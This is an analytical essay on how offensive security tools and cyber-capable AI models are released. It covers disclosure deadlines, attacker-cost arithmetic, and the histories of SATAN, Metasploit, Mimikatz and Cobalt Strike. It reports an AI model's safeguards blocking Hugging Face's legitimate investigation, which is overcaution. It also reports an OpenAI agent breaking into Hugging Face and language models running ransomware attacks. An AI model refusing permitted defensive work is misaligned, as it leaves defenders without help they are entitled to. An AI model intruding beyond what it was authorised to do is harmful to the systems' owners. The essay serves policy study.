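# Release Norms for Dual-Use Offensive Security Tools and AI Models

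## Why publishing an attack tool is a hard choice

Offensive security tools are programs that find flaws in other software and use them to break in. Security researchers call them dual-use because companies hire people to run them against their own systems, while criminals and spies run them against other people's. Some tools are a few lines of code aimed at one flaw, some are large kits, and since about 2024 a growing number use AI models to choose each next step. Whoever builds a tool has to decide whether to publish it, sell it, release it in stages or keep it private.

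A routine task shows the difficulty. Suppose a hospital runs an old version of a web server, and the server's maker announces that old versions have a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. The maker offers a patch. A scanner can read the version number and raise a warning, but the hospital's staff see many such warnings, and other defences may already stop attackers from reaching this flaw. To find out whether an attack would work, a tester sends the server an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not permit. If the command runs, the hospital knows it has to patch now. An authorised attack like this is called a penetration test, and the people who carry it out are called a red team. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) treats exploitation as the step that separates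 a penetration test from a scan.

An intruder would do the same thing with the same exploit, and would also learn that the server is open. The tester and the intruder act differently only afterwards, when the tester writes a report and the intruder copies the patient records. Until then, the only difference is that the tester has the owner's permission, and the exploit works with or without it. A developer who makes the tester's job easier therefore makes the intruder's job easier too, and has to guess who will gain more.

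### Four things a developer can release

A report of a flaw explains where the flaw is and what goes wrong. The reader still has to turn that into an attack, which can be most of the work. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (October 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems. It treats detecting a flaw, producing a demonstration exploit, reproducing the result and patching as separate capabilities, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

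A working exploit saves the reader that labour for one flaw. An exploit framework, such as Metasploit, the best-known example, packages many exploits with the steps that follow a break-in, so a user can pick from a menu.

An autonomous agent or a capable model can also produce exploits that nobody had written when its developer released it. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a plan of work. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students penetration testing. The developer supplies methods and equipment before anyone chooses a target.

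### Disclosure and its deadlines

Decades of argument have produced workable rules for publishing reports and single exploits. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once. This tells users that they are exposed and puts pressure on the vendor (the software's maker) to act, but it gives attackers the same information at the same time. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. According to Happe and colleagues, practitioners have traditionally advocated full disclosure, while vendors advocate coordination. Coordination is now the official norm in the United States, where, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have a disclosure policy.

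Under the older form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor chose when the details of a flaw were published. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade, and the policy FAQ of the company's flaw-hunting team says that many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The team set a deadline of 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not a patch existed. By July 2025 it had counted 2,131 flaws under the deadline and published only 95 of them without a patch. Vendors can evidently meet a deadline, although the count doesn't show when users installed the patches. To give users time to install them, the team adopted its *90+30 policy* in 2021, which delayed the details until 30 days after a patch released within the deadline. If a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, the details would appear on day 77.

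On 13 November 2026 the team dropped that delay. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now publishes details 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been patched. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Until February, the change means later publication, on day 90, for a vendor that patches on day 47, but publication 23 days earlier for one that patches on day 83. There are few exceptions: flaws already under attack, for which Google has a separate policy; details that others have made public; cases where the vendor asks for publication; and rare cases like the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws.

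Silvanovich gives AI as the reason. Language models have made it more likely that an attacker finds the same flaw during the 90 days. They also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Silvanovich treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, while calling that an imperfect model. The team also now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate over each one.

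Vendors objected that an abrupt change would hand attackers unfixed flaws. They added that a hard deadline can push a reported flaw ahead of a worse one in the queue, and that a vendor who cannot meet it may stop trying. Project Zero adopted the gradual schedule in response. The team's list of reports can be used to estimate how hard the schedule will be to meet. As Willis (2025) announced, the list names the vendor and product within about a week of each report, without technical details. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* gives fix times for 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had resolved by 3 November. Vendors fixed 36 of these within 60 days, but only 19 within 30. The maintainers of FreeType, a small open-source font library, took zero to four days, while Samsung's phone division took 36 to 77. Six other reported flaws had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's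 own Android or Pixel products.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is cutting its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The company says it is seeing more cases in which a second party finds the same flaw, but it published no rate. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published in October 2026 after two months of work on the repairs, describes one such case, in which the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and a second firm, Wiz, found it independently.

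The two policies differ on whether to withhold technical details after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before sharing them in full, but Silvanovich argues that such a wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's delay mostly withholds information from defenders if attackers generally read patches within hours, but it still holds off less skilled attackers for a month if only the best ones work that fast. Neither company has published measurements that would show which is the case.

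Some object to letting time pressure drive disclosure. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI cannot override a process built on people and trust. In June 2025, OpenAI chose not to set a default deadline, saying in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its models would find more complex bugs that take longer to fix.

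People also disagree about who should learn of a flaw before the public does. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage process, proposed by OpenAI after the PHP flaws, that would give software distributors, hosting companies and governments early notice of critical flaws. Each would get only the information its job requires, from log entries that indicate an attack to a working exploit. Project Zero refuses most requests for early access because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about who is included. OpenAI's plan is for flaws that affect many products at once. Distributors can't prepare fixes for flaws they haven't heard about, so the added risk of leaks may be worth taking in these cases but not for ordinary bugs.

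### Why a general capability has no patch

All of these rules rely on the flawed software having an owner who can fix it. Once the hospital has patched its server, attackers can use the report and the exploit only against machines that are still unpatched. Security researchers call a flaw with an available patch an n-day, and one without a patch a zero-day. As owners update their machines, fewer remain exposed, and publication does less harm each month.

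A framework stays useful longer than a single exploit because its developers add new exploits as vendors patch old flaws, and its routines for what to do after a break-in do not depend on any single flaw. Happe and colleagues argue that the developer of an exploit for one product can contact its vendor and withhold the code until a patch is out. The developer of a general-purpose agent, they argue, has no vendor to contact because the agent does not target a particular product. They conclude that responsible disclosure of the agent itself is practically infeasible, but they want the flaws it finds reported in the usual way.

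An agent can also get stronger after its release. Its harness usually accepts different models, so a user can swap in a better one years later without the author's knowledge or consent. Happe and colleagues point to cochise, a research agent that two of them built. Its reported success improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025. Anyone reviewing its safety at publication would have assessed a much weaker tool.

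The closest thing to a patch for a dangerous model is control over access. A company that runs the model on its own computers can close accounts or add a classifier, a separate model that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. The company can also respond to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around the safeguards. It can do none of this for a copy that runs on someone else's machine.

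Capable models also weaken the older rules. Project Zero long defended publishing a few unfixed flaws on the grounds that attackers still had work to do. Its reports usually cover one link in a longer chain of exploits, and it argued that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have managed without the report. That argument holds only while the rest of the chain is hard to build.

### What an attack costs

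Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a criminal who wants money. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. Dividing by the number of targets and separating success from failure gives a condition for a single target. An attack pays if

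p × V > F/n + c

where p is the chance of success, V the gain from a success, F the cost of building the tools, n the number of targets that share that cost, and c the cost of working on each target. The right-hand side is the attacker cost.

As an illustration, not an estimate of any real attack, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance (p) of gaining $20,000 (V) from each of 100 targets (n). The tools cost $50,000 in total (F), and the work costs $2,000 per target (c). The expected gain is $1,000 per target, but the tools cost $500 per target and the work another $2,000, so each attempt loses $1,500 on average. If someone publishes an equivalent tool for free, the average loss falls to $1,000. If an agent then does most of the work and c falls to $200, each attempt makes an average profit of $800.

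| Illustrative case | F/n | c | Result per target | Smallest V that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tools, work by hand | $500 | $2,000 | loses $1,500 | $50,000 |
| Published tool, work by hand | $0 | $2,000 | loses $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Published tool and agent | $0 | $200 | gains $800 | $4,000 |
| Own tools and agent | $500 | $200 | gains $300 | $14,000 |

The free tool alone does not make the attack profitable at any number of targets, because the manual work on each one costs more than the attacker can expect to take. The agent does make it profitable, even for an attacker who still has to build the tools. The last column shows that people and firms from whom an attacker could extract $4,000 are newly exposed. They were safe when the threshold was $40,000. This does not prove that published tools are harmless. If c had been $600 from the start, the attack would have lost $100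 per target with private tools and made $400 with a published one.

The same arithmetic explains why obscure software used to be fairly safe. Carlini and colleagues observe that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so F/n is far higher. A model that finds easy flaws in unpopular programs lowers F, and a model that can read a victim's files and tailor blackmail to them raises V.

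In May 2025 they judged their own demonstration attacks still too expensive to be profitable, but expected falling model prices to change that. Three months later *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) estimated a cost of about $0.70 for one complete run of a research prototype in which a language model conducts a ransomware attack. That figure covers the model's input and output, and a real gang would also have to collect and launder the money. By July 2026 Happe and colleagues could cite JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation that a language model had performed entirely. JadePuffer shows that such an attack is possible, but not that it is profitable.

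The inequality leaves out the risk of arrest, which deters some people however much they could gain, but hardly deters others in countries that do not prosecute. It also covers only attackers who want money, not spies, saboteurs or people who are merely curious. Most importantly for a decision about release, it treats p as fixed, although defenders can use the same tool to find and fix their own flaws. In the example with a published tool and an agent, they would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 5% to below 1% to make the attack unprofitable. Whether they can do that depends on how fast they patch and whether they get the tool before attackers do.

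### From open publication to withholding

The most open choice is to publish everything. For a model, this means open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall. A researcher can also publish a finding but hold back the working part, such as the exploit code. A company can limit sales of a tool to buyers it has checked, but a delivered copy can leak.

Staged release gives a capability first to a few people and then to more, on a schedule or as conditions are met. Restricted access limits it to approved users while the provider keeps control, as in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders. A vetted-access programme is a standing form of restricted access in which users prove who they are and what work they do, and the provider loosens the model's cyber safeguards for them. A developer can also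 withhold the tool altogether. These options can be combined. For example, a company's staged release can end in open publication, or the company can keep the tool on its own servers throughout.

Controls on offensive capabilities can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate. Happe and colleagues recount that Opus's safeguards blocked the work, so the company turned to an open-weight model. Happe and colleagues generally favour open weights for reasons like this, but they advise anyone who builds a model with offensive skills to keep its weights closed and verify customers' identities.

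The precedent in AI is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in successively larger versions during 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI left time between versions to study risks and benefits. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model after nine months. *How to Share Dangerous AI* notes that by then OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, so the delay had allowed time for study but had not prevented others from gaining the capability.

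## Exploit frameworks published for everyone

Security researchers released free attack tools online long before anyone had to decide how to release a language model. SATAN, a scanner published in 1995, set off a loud public argument about the practice. The exploit framework Metasploit came out in 2003, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers, came out in 2011. By then, most researchers published their tools unless they had a specific reason not to.

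### SATAN

Dan Farmer, a security specialist at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, and Wietse Venema, of Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN) to find weak spots on many machines at once. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995) describes how it worked. The user opened a web browser, entered a machine or a whole domain, and chose a light, normal or heavy scan. A light scan listed the machines and some of their services. A normal scan connected to more services to work out which flaws might be present, and a heavy scan also checked for known mistakes, such as directories that strangers could write to. SATAN then explained each problem and how to fix it.

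SATAN found security flaws but did not use them to break in. *What SATAN Is* (1995) said that intruders already had more intrusive tools, and that SATAN's developers had such tools too but did not intend to give them away. So even this famously open release held back the exploits. The Independent reported that the flaws were all already public, but that only dedicated administrators knew where to look; SATAN made them easy to find. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), which handled reports of internet break-ins, judged that this alone increased the threat to sites that had not fixed the flaws. It also warned that other people might add code that did break in.

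Farmer argued that a public scanner would force managers to fix flaws they had been ignoring. *Philosophical Musings* explains why the scanner, SATAN, was not given only to trusted people. It says that earlier attempts to limit security tools had made things worse, because intruders got the tools anyway while arbitrary rules shut out people with a legitimate need. The hacker Kevin Mitnick soon provided an example by taking an early copy of SATAN when he broke into Farmer's own system (Erickson, 1995, *Call Me Irresponsible*).

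The critics were not persuaded. Erickson quotes Mike Higgins, head of the US Defense Department's computer-security team, who compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Donn Parker, a security consultant at the research institute SRI, compared it to giving away rocket launchers in schools and libraries. Farmer admitted that some people would suffer serious damage. Silicon Graphics fired him a few days before the release. *Sun Hires Satan Software Designer* (Los Angeles Times, May 1995) reported that Sun Microsystems had rehired him on condition that he not work on SATAN on company time or equipment.

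The release was more careful than the comparisons with weapons suggest. Emergency response teams had been testing SATAN for weeks, according to a notice circulated with AUSCERT's *An overview of SATAN* (1995). The CERT Coordination Center examined an early version and told administrators which flaws the tool checked for. Fisher, who worked for the US Energy Department's response team, published a list of remedies on 29 March, a week before the release on 5 April, and announced Courtney, a program that detected SATAN's scans. Defenders had time to prepare, though not a full head start, because ISS, a weaker scanner, was already free and Mitnick had a copy of SATAN.

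The predicted disaster did not happen. Two days after the release, Klaus (1995) joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived, and added that SATAN was too big and slow to attract many hackers. But Klaus wrote ISS, a competing product, and two days was too short to test the predictions well. Parker's own concession is better evidence. According to *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), a Pessimists Archive retrospective sponsored by the free-speech organisation FIRE, Parker acknowledged a month after the release that the predictions had not yet come true, although people had downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. Nobody seems to have counted the break-ins that began with a SATAN scan, so smaller harms could have gone unnoticed.

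The benefits were also smaller than Farmer had hoped. In late 1996 he used SATAN to survey more than 2,200 websites without asking their owners. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) reported that he rated 31% of them highly vulnerable and another 34% somewhat vulnerable. Venema thought the figures were conservative because SATAN recognised only widely known problems. No earlier survey existed for comparison, so the figures can't show whether SATAN had improved security. But after twenty months of free scanning and front-page publicity, many administrators had still not closed well-known holes.

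### Metasploit

HD Moore started Metasploit because his tools frustrated him. In 2003 he was a penetration tester at a small security firm, where his team relied on exploits collected from the internet. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, recalls that these were mostly useless for professional work. Many were written for one exact set-up and lacked the information a tester would need to adapt them. His managers said there was no time to build anything better, so he did it in his spare time, at first as a game in which the exploits were the weapons and the target network was the map.

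The framework separates the exploit, which gets into a machine, from the payload, the code that then runs on it. A tester can use the same payload with different exploits, and someone who writes a new exploit does not have to write a payload for it. Version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. Version 2.0 followed in April 2004 with 19 exploits, all rewritten from scratch, and 27 payloads. A kit like this reduces an attacker's effort in building tools and the work on each target, which are the two terms in the attacker-cost inequality.

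Most people who responded to Metasploit 1.0 told Moore that it was a terrible idea or badly made. In a 2019 interview with Rapid7, which had since bought the project, he recalled that people thought many of its uses should be illegal. Others accused him of "arming the script kids", meaning people who run attacks they do not understand. Moore replied in Infosecurity Magazine's *HD Moore, Chief Security Officer at Rapid7* that criminals would get into systems without Metasploit, so publishing it gave administrators the same chance to test their own.

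Rapid7, which sold a scanner, bought Metasploit in October 2009. Dark Reading's *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7* reports that the company wanted exploits to show customers which of the flaws its scanner found could be exploited, which the hospital in the earlier example also needed to know. Moore's main worry was that a buyer would close the code, but Rapid7 kept it open because outside contributors had kept the project going. The number of contributors grew from 17 in 2009 to about 150 in 2014, according to Rapid7 (2014). Open publication was therefore good for Rapid7's business. That doesn't make Moore's argument wrong, but the argument needs independent evidence as much as a company's argument for restricting its own product does.

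The evidence on attackers' use of Metasploit is mixed. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that the security firm Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 command-and-control servers in 2020. Intruders use these machines to send orders to computers they have broken into. Metasploit accounted for 1,122 of them and Cobalt Strike, a commercial kit, for 1,441, together a quarter of the total. Some may have belonged to hired testers, who use the same software. Even so, many intruders evidently found Metasploit worth using, though the count doesn't show whether they needed it.

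### Mimikatz

Windows used to keep users' passwords in memory in a form that a program with full control of the machine could recover. An intruder who has taken over one computer can use Mimikatz to recover these passwords and log in to other computers as those users, which security researchers call lateral movement.

Its author, the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, told Wired in 2017 that he had reported the weakness to Microsoft. The company did not regard it as a real flaw, because an attacker needed control of the machine first, and Delpy published the program in 2011 to prove that it was. He later released the source code. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a blog post defending open publication, says he did so after intelligence agents stole a copy at a security conference in Russia, but gives no source. If the account is right, Delpy was deciding whether to give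 everyone a tool that a capable attacker already had, which is easier than deciding whether to publish one that nobody else has.

Both sides of the later dispute could cite the effects of Mimikatz's release. Patrick Fussell, who runs attack simulations at IBM, writes in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that the tool became a staple of state-backed intrusions almost immediately. The blog scriptjunkie.us, in its outline of the debate, credits Mimikatz with embarrassing Microsoft into adding new protections for sensitive Windows processes and eventually Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. Credential Guard appeared with Windows 10 in 2015, four years after Mimikatz. Attackers could use the tool throughout those years, and afterwards on any machine that lacked the new protection.

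This is probably the strongest example of public tools forcing a vendor to fix things. By Delpy's account, notifying Microsoft privately had already failed. But it is only one example, and Microsoft might have made the same changes after enough intrusions with private tools.

### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Not everyone in the industry published by default. A teaching case from Santa Clara University describes how two members of the attack team at Salesforce, a software company, planned to release Meatpistol, a tool that cut the time it took to produce new versions of malicious code from days to seconds. Just before their conference talk, an executive told them not to release the code, and then told them to cancel the talk, but they gave it anyway.

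The wider argument intensified in 2019, when Andrew Thompson, who worked at the incident-response firm Mandiant, published an essay against the unrestricted release of offensive security tools. He agreed that testers need them but objected to putting them on the public internet. Richard Bejtlich, a security strategist at the company Corelight, agreed with Thompson. Miessler's *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control* quotes Bejtlich, who was exasperated that the developers of Empire, a framework for controlling Windows machines after a break-in, were improving it even though they had predicted that attackers would go on using it.

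Bejtlich argued in *Security community tools help intruders* that defenders had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive while researchers paid the attackers' development costs. The security researcher Amit Serper replied that state-backed groups deprived of Empire would build something unknown, which they often do anyway. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blogger writing as daniel-infosec made the good point that having to build a tool would take time and money the groups could not spend on anything else. That point seems strongest for ordinary criminals, who have less to spend. Serper's holds better for a well-funded government, although a government may have reasons to prefer a public tool.

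One such reason is that a public tool makes its user harder to identify. If only one group has a tool, finding it on a victim's machine is a clue to who broke in, but anyone can download Metasploit. Bejtlich argues that this harms governments' efforts to indict or sanction intruders. *Misconceptions* replies that investigators should use other clues, and that attackers who gain anonymity from public tools are easier to detect because defenders know those tools well. Easier detection may make up for the lost anonymity clue for a company that only wants the intruder out, but it does little to help a prosecutor who has to name someone.

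Easier detection also helps only if someone is doing the detecting. Bejtlich cited a 2018 Gartner survey of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, in which 35% had no security staff. daniel-infosec similarly thinks that most companies can barely manage basic security, and so will not study each new tool and write rules to catch it. The best reply is that makers of security products can write the rules once and send them to every customer. This helps small firms only if they buy such products and keep them running.

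Bejtlich also worries about proliferation. A technique that a few top groups use against a few targets becomes available to every criminal once a researcher publishes a tool for it. Defenders of publication answer that secrecy fails anyway. *Misconceptions* points to the Shadow Brokers, who stole attack tools from the US National Security Agency and published them, and argues that a group of approved testers would hardly do better than the NSA at keeping tools private. It adds that vendors fixed several flaws as a result, and that organisations that installed the patches could avoid WannaCry, a worm that reused one of the leaked exploits. But WannaCry also shows that publication can harm those who don't patch. Although the theft is a good argument against relying on secrecy, it is a poor reason to publish tools that might otherwise have stayed private for a while.

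Newcomers and small organisations are the most likely to lose from restrictions. scriptjunkie.us' *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019) includes the argument that shared code lets people without money or connections learn the trade and show what they can do. daniel-infosec concedes that restrictions would keep some people out, but compares this with medicine, where some drugs are sold freely and others need a prescription. A similar system for hacking tools would need an institution that could license testers fairly, and he says offensive security does not yet have one.

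Advocates also value tools as proof. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* argues that a successful hack disproves a company's claim that its product is secure. Thompson's position allows showing the hack privately to the vendor or a customer. That works when the recipient responds, but Delpy's dealings with Microsoft are an example of it failing.

Miessler's test is whether defenders can learn from a tool. If they can, he favours publishing more tools. If a tool is too good to defend against, or its likely victims can't improve, he is willing to discuss controls. The test is sensible but hard to apply, since the same release reaches a bank with a large security team and a town hall with none. Bejtlich saw no point in asking researchers to keep their tools private, and instead asked them to include advice on detection and countermeasures when they published, roughly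 as Fisher's team had done for SATAN.

### Litvak's map of who used what

Both camps were arguing mostly from experience. In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, tried to supply data. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) explains that he concentrated on code libraries, which incident reports tend to miss because attackers build them into larger programs.

Compiler settings can change the machine code that the same source code produces, so Litvak compiled each project under many settings, extracted the resulting code patterns and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. When a pattern turned up in a sample that analysts had already tied to a group, he could link that group to the tool. The Daily Swig (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' published reports, for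 a total of 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129.

He found users at every level, from petty criminals to government agencies, but some kinds of tool were much more popular than others.

| Kind of tool | What attackers use it for | What Litvak found |
|---|---|---|
| Memory injection library | Running code inside another program | Among the most adopted; ReflectiveDllInjection led, then MemoryModule |
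| Remote access tool | Controlling a machine from afar | Among the most adopted; Empire, Powersploit and Quasar led |
| Lateral movement tool | Getting from one machine to others | Mimikatz dominated |
| Bypass for Windows permission prompts | Gaining higher privileges | UACME led; Asian groups seemed to prefer Win7Elevate |
| Credential stealer | Collecting saved logins | Little used |

The last row is a useful exception. Litvak thought that attackers ignored the free credential stealers because underground forums offered better ones. Publishing or withholding a tool changes little for attackers who already have a superior substitute. (He counted Mimikatz under lateral movement, although it steals credentials too.)

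Litvak sorted the attackers into three levels of skill. The least skilled copied code without understanding it and often forgot to remove text that identified it. A middle group, mostly criminals, could adapt the tools. The most skilled worked them into their own toolsets or used frameworks sparingly. Turla, a state-linked espionage group, had been using Metasploit for its initial break-ins for two years. Litvak told The Daily Swig that if an attempt failed, the victim found only traces of a program that anyone could have used. Turla's use of Metasploit supports Bejtlich's point about attribution and is evidence against the idea that capable attackers have no use for public tools.

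The study also found that public code can help defenders, because attackers who reuse it carry over patterns that defenders can search for. In June 2020, Intezer searched for MemoryModule and found Lazarus group programs that had previously gone almost undetected.

The map shows which groups used which tools, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. Litvak started from leading projects, so the typical tool on the internet probably has fewer criminal users than those he studied. He acknowledged that he had no comparable data on benefits. He was ambivalent himself, and had the most doubts about remote access tools and command-and-control frameworks, which give an intruder nearly everything at once. Criminals have continued to adopt such frameworks. In October 2025, The Hacker News' *Russian Ransomware Gangs Weaponize Open-Source AdaptixC2 for Advanced Attacks* (2025) reported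 that they were using a newer free one.

### Making a published tool less useful to attackers

Litvak also noticed that attackers rarely used tools with features that required deeper understanding, even when they were clearly powerful. He therefore advised researchers to add complexity to their tools or, if they couldn't, to put unusual values in the code so that defenders could recognise it.

The evidence doesn't fully support the advice on complexity. Attackers may have avoided the complex tools because they had simpler ways to do the same thing. If so, making the simpler ways harder would only send attackers elsewhere. Complexity also burdens the hospital's tester, who may have less time to learn a tool than a criminal does. Someone can also remove the complexity, as Moore did when he wrote Metasploit. The public exploits of 2003 were awkward and poorly documented, and Metasploit made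 them easy for everyone to use. Language models can also weaken this protection because they can read confusing manuals. Fussell adds that less experienced attackers once needed time to get a published technique working, which gave defenders a delay, and that AI models trained on public research are shortening it. He expects researchers to share their newest work in closed groups instead of publishing it.

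Making code recognisable is a better idea than making it complex, though it helps defenders detect attacks rather than discouraging attackers. Litvak's example was Mimikatz, which can forge the digital tickets that Windows networks use to prove who someone is. By default, it makes them valid for ten years, which is so unusually long that defenders can look for it. Mimikatz still dominated its category, so the marker did not put attackers off, and those who know about it can change the number. It should mainly catch the copy-and-paste group, who leave the defaults unchanged, and only on networks where somebody checks. Still, adding a marker takes the author almost no effort and doesn't hinder honest testers, unlike adding complexity. Litvak's own method relies on patterns in the compiled code, which are harder to remove than a single odd value.

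### Do published exploits lead to more attacks?

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), by Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare flaws that their finders had published immediately with flaws disclosed in other ways. After immediate disclosure, attacks began to spread sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower, possibly because defenders also reacted sooner. The study covers the disclosure of flaws, with or without a working exploit, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of exploit frameworks.

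The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw, so that companies can decide what to patch first. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues built the original version, released in 2019, from about 25,000 flaws published between mid-2016 and mid-2018. Security sensors had recorded attacks on fewer than 4% of them within a year. They fitted a logistic regression, a model in which each feature of a flaw multiplies the odds of attack by a fixed amount. In this model, published proof-of-concept code multiplies the odds by about 4.5 (a coefficient of 1.50), and a ready-to-use exploit in a framework such as Metasploit multiplies them by about 7.4 (a coefficient of 2.00). If a flaw without a framework exploit had a 1% chance of attack, an otherwise identical flaw with one would have a chance of about 7%.

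These differences are large enough that a company should consider them when deciding what to patch, but a researcher can't use them to estimate how much harm publishing an exploit would do. Flaws in popular software that give an attacker full control attract both criminals and exploit writers, and the model's other features, such as the vendor's name, only partly adjust for that. Sometimes researchers write an exploit because they have already seen attacks. Detection may also exaggerate the link between public exploits and attacks, because sensors recognise known attacks and a public exploit makes it easier to write a detection rule. An attack that uses private code may never enter the data.

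Neither study counts the break-ins that defenders prevented by testing their own machines, and both record attempted attacks more reliably than successful ones. To isolate the effect of publication, researchers would need to compare similar flaws whose exploits were published at different times for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the flaws were, such as the date of a conference. They would then have to track both attacks and patching.

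## Cobalt Strike: an attack tool sold only to vetted buyers

Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack kit from 2012, is the best-documented case of restricted release before AI. Its first maker, Strategic Cyber LLC, vetted buyers, and so does Fortra, the security company that acquired Cobalt Strike in 2020. Yet in the 2020 count of command-and-control servers, more ran Cobalt Strike than Metasploit, which anyone can get for free.

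### What buyers get and how they qualify

Red teams use Cobalt Strike after they have broken into a network. The team installs a program called Beacon on a computer it has taken over, and Beacon receives instructions from the team's server. The team can then run commands, copy files and move to other machines. In the hospital example, a red team that got in through the old web server would then act as a ransomware gang might, to see whether the staff notice and how they respond.

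The exercise is only useful if the tool behaves like real malware. Fortra writes in its compliance statement that it aims for Cobalt Strike to "differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", and concedes that the dual-use problem grows as the product gets better at this.

Fortra therefore screens every order and trial request. It checks foreign buyers against US lists of prohibited parties, and considers where the user is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Only approved users can download the software. Fortra deliberately makes the trial version worse at evading defences, and the paid version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates. Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing* gives a starting price of $3,540 per user per year.

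Strategic Cyber LLC once described screening a request that appeared to come from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real and its location raised no concern, but the company refused because it could not see why the department would need Cobalt Strike. It then received a follow-up email under the name "Minolta Copier". Someone had apparently broken into the department's printer and was using its email account. By considering the purpose of the request, the company turned away an impostor who would have passed a check of the organisation's identity. However, this is a single success that the seller chose to publish.

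Export rules also limit the countries and types of user Fortra can sell Cobalt Strike to, because the US Commerce Department classifies it as encryption software. Fortra reports every export sale and trial to the government. The United States has since written controls aimed at hacking tools, but the law firm Akin Gump explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* that these generally exclude products classified as encryption.

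### How criminals got it anyway

The trial version was the first weak point. According to Recorded Future's *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers*, users could at one time download it immediately. Criminals cracked it (altered it to run without a valid licence), and unauthorised copies began to appear on dark web markets. They also cracked older full versions. *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors* (Paganini, 2024) reports that Google researchers identified 34 cracked releases in November 2022. Someone also offered the source code of version 4.0 on a criminal forum, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Although Fortra could refuse to sell to a buyer, it had no way to recall these copies.

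Some criminals bought genuine licences. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that internal messages from the ransomware gang Conti suggest it spent about $60,000 on Cobalt Strike, half for the licence and half for a legitimate company that secretly bought it on Conti's behalf. Getting around vetting roughly doubled the price, but a gang that used the software to attack 100 victims would have paid only $600 for each. Conti presumably wanted a current version, since it could have got an old one for free.

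In the two years to July 2023, criminals used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to try to infect about 1.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. That figure includes devices they failed to infect. The best-known victim was Ireland's Health Service Executive. In 2021 an employee there opened a malicious spreadsheet, and the intruders spent weeks moving from hospital to hospital with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. By the time they demanded a ransom, they controlled more than 80% of the IT system, and the service had to take more than 100,000 people offline.

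Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* links ransomware families that used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft also saw groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies. These figures don't show how many attacks would have failed without Cobalt Strike, and a gang as rich as Conti could have paid for another tool.

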